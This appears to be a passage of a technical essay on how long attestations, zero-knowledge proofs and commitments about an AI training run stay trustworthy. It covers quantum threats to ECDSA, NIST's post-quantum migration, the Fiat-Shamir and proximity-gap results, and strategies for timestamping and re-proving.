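A newly discovered flaw in a chip can also cast doubt on old reports, even if nobody stole a key. AMD released its first fix for the FABRICKED forgery in November 2025, so any earlier report from an affected processor could be false, however good its timestamp. An attestation tends to lose value over time because researchers will probably have published many more flaws in 2026 processors by 2036, and all of them will apply to reports that passed every check at the time.

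To check the report, the verifier also needs the vendor's certificates and revocation lists, and the source code and tools to rebuild the measured program. Intel expects to support SGX only into the early 2030s, so the verifier should save its own copies of all these files in 2026.

### Quantum computers and today's signatures

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP sign reports with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The secret key is a large number x. The public key is the sum of x copies of a fixed point on a curve, which the signer computes using a shortcut. Recovering x from the public key would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps on the widely used P-256 curve. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a sufficiently large quantum computer do it quickly.

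An attacker with such a computer wouldn't need access to a server. The attacker could work out the vendor's private root key from the public key in its certificate, then certify processors that never existed. Revoking a single certificate wouldn't prevent this.

Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer this powerful. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum to federal agencies, says one may arrive "in the coming decade". On 27 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final plan for replacing vulnerable methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable signatures and key exchange after 2030, meaning people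 may still use them at their own risk. After 2035, it will disallow them for protecting anything new.

A longer key won't give more time, because the change covers every approved key size for elliptic curves and for RSA, the other common family, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires the most important federal systems to move sooner, with new key exchange by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031.

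These rules don't bind a private AI developer, and a genuine ECDSA signature from 2026 will still be genuine in 2036. But a verifier in 2036 would have little reason to trust it without independent evidence of when it was made. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that past cryptographic transitions have taken 10 to 20 years. Many machines may therefore still be using the old schemes when the deadline arrives.

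Device attestation has to change too, as Vought tells the agencies. Chip designers have started, and the second version of Caliptra, an open security chip design, supports ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Before a buyer can get post-quantum attestation of a training run, the processor's maker still has to build this design into the processor and use ML-DSA to sign reports from protected virtual machines.

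The verifier must also check which signature algorithm is used in every certificate above the report. If the report has an ML-DSA signature but the vendor's root certificate uses ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge the root's signature and certify their own ML-DSA key. If the chip accepts firmware with an ECDSA signature, the attacker could also install firmware that signs false reports.

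During the transition, a chip could sign each report with both an old and a new scheme, and the verifier would accept the report only if both signatures were valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes. This protects against a mistake in the new scheme, which has been tested for less time. However, Vought warns that such hybrids are complicated and take a lot of resources.

The new signatures are longer. An ECDSA signature on P-256 takes up 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes up 2,420 bytes, according to Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. For the 50,000 server records in the regulator's example, the signatures would grow from 3.2 megabytes to 121 megabytes. That is negligible beside a single 810-gigabyte checkpoint, so the delay comes mainly from replacing chips and certificates rather than from storage.

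### What each kind of proof assumes

Proof systems also depend on assumptions that may fail, and some will probably fail much sooner than others:

| Kind of proof | Secret left over from setup? | Could a large quantum computer forge it? | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based, such as Groth16 | Yes | Yes | A few hundred bytes |
| Elliptic curves without pairings | No | Yes | Usually kilobytes |
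| Hash-based, such as Stwo | No | No known way | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes |

A pairing is an operation that lets a verifier check multiplications between numbers hidden in points on a curve. Pairings make proofs tiny, but the usual systems that use them depend on a one-time setup secret. Designers therefore create the secret in a ceremony with many participants, and the setup is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share. A verifier who expects to rely on the proof in 2036 should take part in the ceremony, because a forged proof would pass verification and nobody could tell afterwards whether the participants had colluded.

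Hash-based proof systems need no secret setup. Their security depends mainly on nobody being able to find hash collisions, and known quantum methods help much less with that than with breaking elliptic curves. A system can avoid a secret setup and still depend on elliptic curves, so avoiding one isn't enough to protect against quantum attacks.

Scaramuzza and colleagues list post-quantum security and a setup without secrets among their five criteria for choosing a proof system for AI audits. But the two systems they timed, Halo2 and Groth16, use elliptic curves, which are not post-quantum secure. They also describe ZkAudit's training proofs as based on Halo2. These systems are sensible choices for an audit that will be over in a month, but not for a record that has to last ten years.

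### The Fiat-Shamir attack

The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. The usual security argument treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, although a real hash function is a program that anyone can run.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this difference to attack a widely studied proof system built on sumcheck. The verifier compares a program's claimed output with its real output by turning each into a polynomial and checking both at one random point. With Fiat-Shamir, that point is a hash. They wrote a program that computes the same hash while it runs and uses it to choose an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at the point the verifier will check, so the verifier accepts a false claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains their paper in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025).

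The attack works with any hash function, but only if the cheater chooses the program and the program can compute the hash. It doesn't break the hash function or the interactive version of the proof. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations where it works "highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow, though he says the result rules out a general proof that Fiat-Shamir is secure.

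A designer can block the published attack by choosing a hash function too complex for the approved programs to compute. For a training claim, the verifier should also fix the program. An ordinary training step doesn't need to compute the proof system's hash, so a reviewer could spot one that did. The private specification in the June 2026 design would need more care, because the developer decides what goes into it and the auditor sees only its hash. If the final version uses Fiat-Shamir, the public proof program should reject any specification that could describe the proof system's hash function.

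Going back to interactive proofs would avoid the attack, but only the participants would know that the random numbers came after the prover's messages. Someone who reads the transcript in 2036 couldn't rule out that the two sides made it up together. The prover and verifier could instead take each random number from a public source that publishes a new one every minute, and timestamp each of the prover's messages before the next number appears. The 30 rounds of the earlier sumcheck example would then take about half an hour.

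### The proximity-gap conjectures

The other surprise of 2025 affected hash-based proofs. In these proofs, the prover turns the values in a computation into a polynomial, evaluates it at many more points than are needed to determine it, and commits to the list of results with a Merkle tree. The verifier opens a few random entries to check that the list comes from a polynomial. To save work, the prover first combines many lists using random multipliers, and the verifier checks only the combination.

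This is safe if the combination exposes any bad list in it. Roughly, the property needed is that if enough random combinations of two lists are close to genuine polynomial lists, then both original lists are close too (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*). The question is how far from genuine a list can be before the guarantee fails.

Let R be the rate, the share of points that would be enough to determine the polynomial. If the prover evaluates it at twice as many points as necessary, R is 1/2. Researchers had proved the guarantee for lists in which up to about 1 − √R of the entries are wrong, a limit that Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, call the Johnson radius. Many designers assumed that it held almost up to 1 − R. If a check misses a wrong entry with probability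 √R under the proven limit and R under the conjecture, then q checks all miss with probability

(√R)^q under the proven limit, or R^q under the conjecture

A common target is a chance of at most 1 in 2^128, known as 128-bit security. With R = 1/2, the conjecture requires 128 checks and the proven limit requires 256. A designer who relied on the conjecture and used 128 checks would have a proven guarantee of only 64 bits. (These figures leave out smaller sources of error and the extra puzzles that some systems make the prover solve.)

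In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* proved that several conjectures that had supported the security and efficiency of many current proof systems are false at their most optimistic limit. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, two other papers published around the same time also disproved the main conjecture.

The disproofs left the proven limit intact, and they don't give a cheater a practical way to forge proofs in every system that relied on the conjectures. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes them as slightly reducing conjectured security. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* has a more alarmed tone. Both accounts are consistent with the mathematics, because the security a system loses depends on how close to the limit its designer set the parameters.

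Crites and Stewart proposed modified conjectures that avoid their counterexamples. The Ethereum Foundation, whose blockchain would rely on such proofs, chose to stop depending on conjectures. It now wants 128 bits of provable security, CryptoSlate reports. Provable security is also the better choice for a training record. Doubling the number of checks makes the proof longer but adds little to the proving time, because the prover has already built the Merkle trees.

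A developer should also leave a margin, because attackers have ten years to work on a record that has to last that long. If someone found an attack as fast as a 64-bit guarantee allows, 10,000 GPUs each trying a billion possibilities a second would need about three weeks to forge a proof. At 128 bits, they would need about a billion billion years.

### Why no commitment can hide and bind forever

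An enclave's report or a proof normally refers to the dataset through a commitment, so the record's reliability also depends on how long the commitment stays secure. No commitment can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power.

Suppose the developer computes a commitment c = Com(m, r) from a message m and a random number r. If c hides m unconditionally, it must be equally consistent with every other possible message m′, so some random number r′ must give Com(m′, r′) = c. A developer with unlimited computing power could find r′ and claim to have committed to m′, so the commitment isn't binding. If c is consistent with only one message, anybody with unlimited computing power could find that message by trying every message and random number until a pair gave c, so the commitment doesn't hide m. The same reasoning applies if each property may fail with some tiny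 probability.

Pedersen commitments, which many proof systems use, hide their contents unconditionally. They have the form

c = g^m × h^r

where g and h are public, and h = g^x for some x that nobody is supposed to know. A quantum computer could find x. The developer could then open the commitment to any other message m′ by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/x. So in 2036 a developer might produce a clean dataset that fits its 2026 commitment perfectly. It still couldn't use x to read anyone else's data from a commitment.

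If a commitment binds unconditionally, the developer can never swap the dataset, but anyone who kept a copy of the commitment might be able to recover the dataset with a future computer. A hospital therefore shouldn't publish such a commitment for patient records.

Unconditional binding is impractical for a large dataset because the commitment can't be shorter than the data it fixes. A 32-byte commitment must match a vast number of possible datasets, just as a hash function must have collisions. For the 15 trillion tokens of the Apertus run, an unconditionally binding commitment would take up about 30 terabytes even at two bytes per token.

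Developers therefore have to rely on a computational assumption for binding, and a hash function like SHA-256 is a much safer choice for this than an elliptic curve. If the hash input includes a long secret random number, the hash should also hide the data very well.

### Secrets that someone can store

A zero-knowledge proof can still protect its secret after computers become able to forge proofs of the same kind. To show that a proof reveals nothing, cryptographers describe a simulator, an algorithm that produces imitation proofs without knowing the secret. In statistical zero knowledge, the imitations follow almost exactly the same distribution as real proofs, so even unlimited computing power would reveal practically nothing about the secret. Groth16 has this property. A quantum computer in 2036 could forge a new Groth16 proof, but it couldn't extract the model's weights from an old one.

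Some systems offer only computational zero knowledge, which lasts as long as it remains too hard to tell imitation proofs from real ones, and others offer none. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that people who work on blockchains often use "ZK" for any short proof of correct computation, whether or not it hides the inputs. A hash-based proof without random masking reveals some values from the computation wherever the verifier opens an entry. A developer that publishes such proofs for its training run can't withdraw them later.

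An enclave has a different weakness, because the developer sends it encrypted data over a network and an eavesdropper can record the traffic. If the developer and the enclave agreed on their encryption key using elliptic curves, a quantum computer could recover the key in 2036 and decrypt traffic recorded in 2026. The White House order warns that foreign adversaries may already be collecting American data for this purpose. The weights may have little commercial value after ten years, but patients will still want their diagnoses kept private.

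The developer can prevent this now, at least for new traffic. Vought describes a hybrid key exchange for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web connections. The two sides agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard, and derive the encryption key from both. The symmetric encryption of the data can stay the same, because NIST still approves methods with at least 128 bits of security, as MeriTalk reports. A developer that rents a machine to run the prover should take the same precaution, because it has to upload its secrets there too.

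### If elliptic curves fail in 2033

Suppose somebody announces in 2033 a quantum computer that can break elliptic curves. The developer entered some of its 2026 evidence in a widely copied hash chain that year, but not all of it:

| Evidence from 2026 | In the hash chain since 2026 | No independent timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation signed with ECDSA | Still as good as the chip | Worthless |
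| Pairing-based proof | Still good, if nobody kept the setup secret | Worthless |
| Hash-based proof | Still good | Still good, but its date is uncertain |
| Pedersen commitment to the dataset | The developer can open it to other data | The developer can open it to other data |
| SHA-256 commitment to the dataset | Still good | Still binding, but its date is uncertain |

The attestation and the pairing-based proof in the hash chain can still be relied on because nobody had a quantum computer that could forge them in 2026. The chain can't protect the Pedersen commitment, because a developer with such a computer could open the same commitment to a different dataset. The pairing-based proof would then be of little use, since nobody could be sure which dataset it was about. A developer that uses Pedersen commitments should therefore also enter a SHA-256 commitment to the same data in the chain,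 and prove while elliptic curves are still secure that the two commitments match.

Timestamps signed with ECDSA could also be forged. A timestamping service that relies on signatures has to re-sign all its old records with a post-quantum scheme before 2033. A service that uses a hash chain doesn't need to do this, because existing copies of the chain are enough to protect the old records.

A timestamp on an old proof gives less protection against a new mathematical attack than against a new quantum computer. If a researcher publishes a classical attack on a proof system in 2033, a cheater might have secretly found it in 2026, and a timestamp from 2026 can't rule that out. A secret quantum computer raises a similar doubt, but only about evidence from the last few years before such a machine is announced, since hardly anyone would suspect that one existed in 2026.

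### Proving it again

If a proof has lost its value, a developer that still has the dataset, the random seed and the starting weights can prove the same statement in 2034 with a newer proof system. It doesn't need the original machines, because the calculation gives the same result whenever anyone performs it. The commitments must still be binding, and the hash chain must show that they date from 2026. Otherwise the developer could invent a more convenient training run and prove that one.

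A new proof of 1,000 sampled steps would cost another $14 million at the June 2026 design's estimated prices. The developer would also need stored checkpoints. If it hadn't kept them, it would have to recreate them by repeating parts of the training, with exactly the same rounding as the original GPUs, which may no longer exist.

An attestation reports an event on a particular chip, so nobody can make a new one for the same event. If the attestation key was stolen, the developer can only repeat the whole run in a newer enclave. In the design's example, that would cost another $100 million, though computation may be cheaper by 2034. Getting exactly the same weights from the repeated run would support the original claim about the data and procedure, but a mismatch may come from either fraud or a difference in rounding.

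Neither an attestation nor a proof can recreate evidence that a cluster did nothing else in August 2026, such as readings from a network tap. The verifier has to collect and timestamp this evidence during the run.

Storing patient records so that a developer can prove its claim again also gives thieves more time to steal them, and privacy law may require the developer to delete them before it needs a new proof. Before deleting anything, the developer could make a hash-based proof with a wide security margin and timestamp it. If somebody later broke that proof system, nobody could make a replacement proof because the records would be gone.

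A developer that can keep its data could use the same method to wait for proof technology to mature. In 2026 it could file commitments like those a regulator might require, plus a commitment to the random seed, and then prove the claim in 2030 if the technology is ready. Until then, the verifier would have only the developer's word that the run took place as described.
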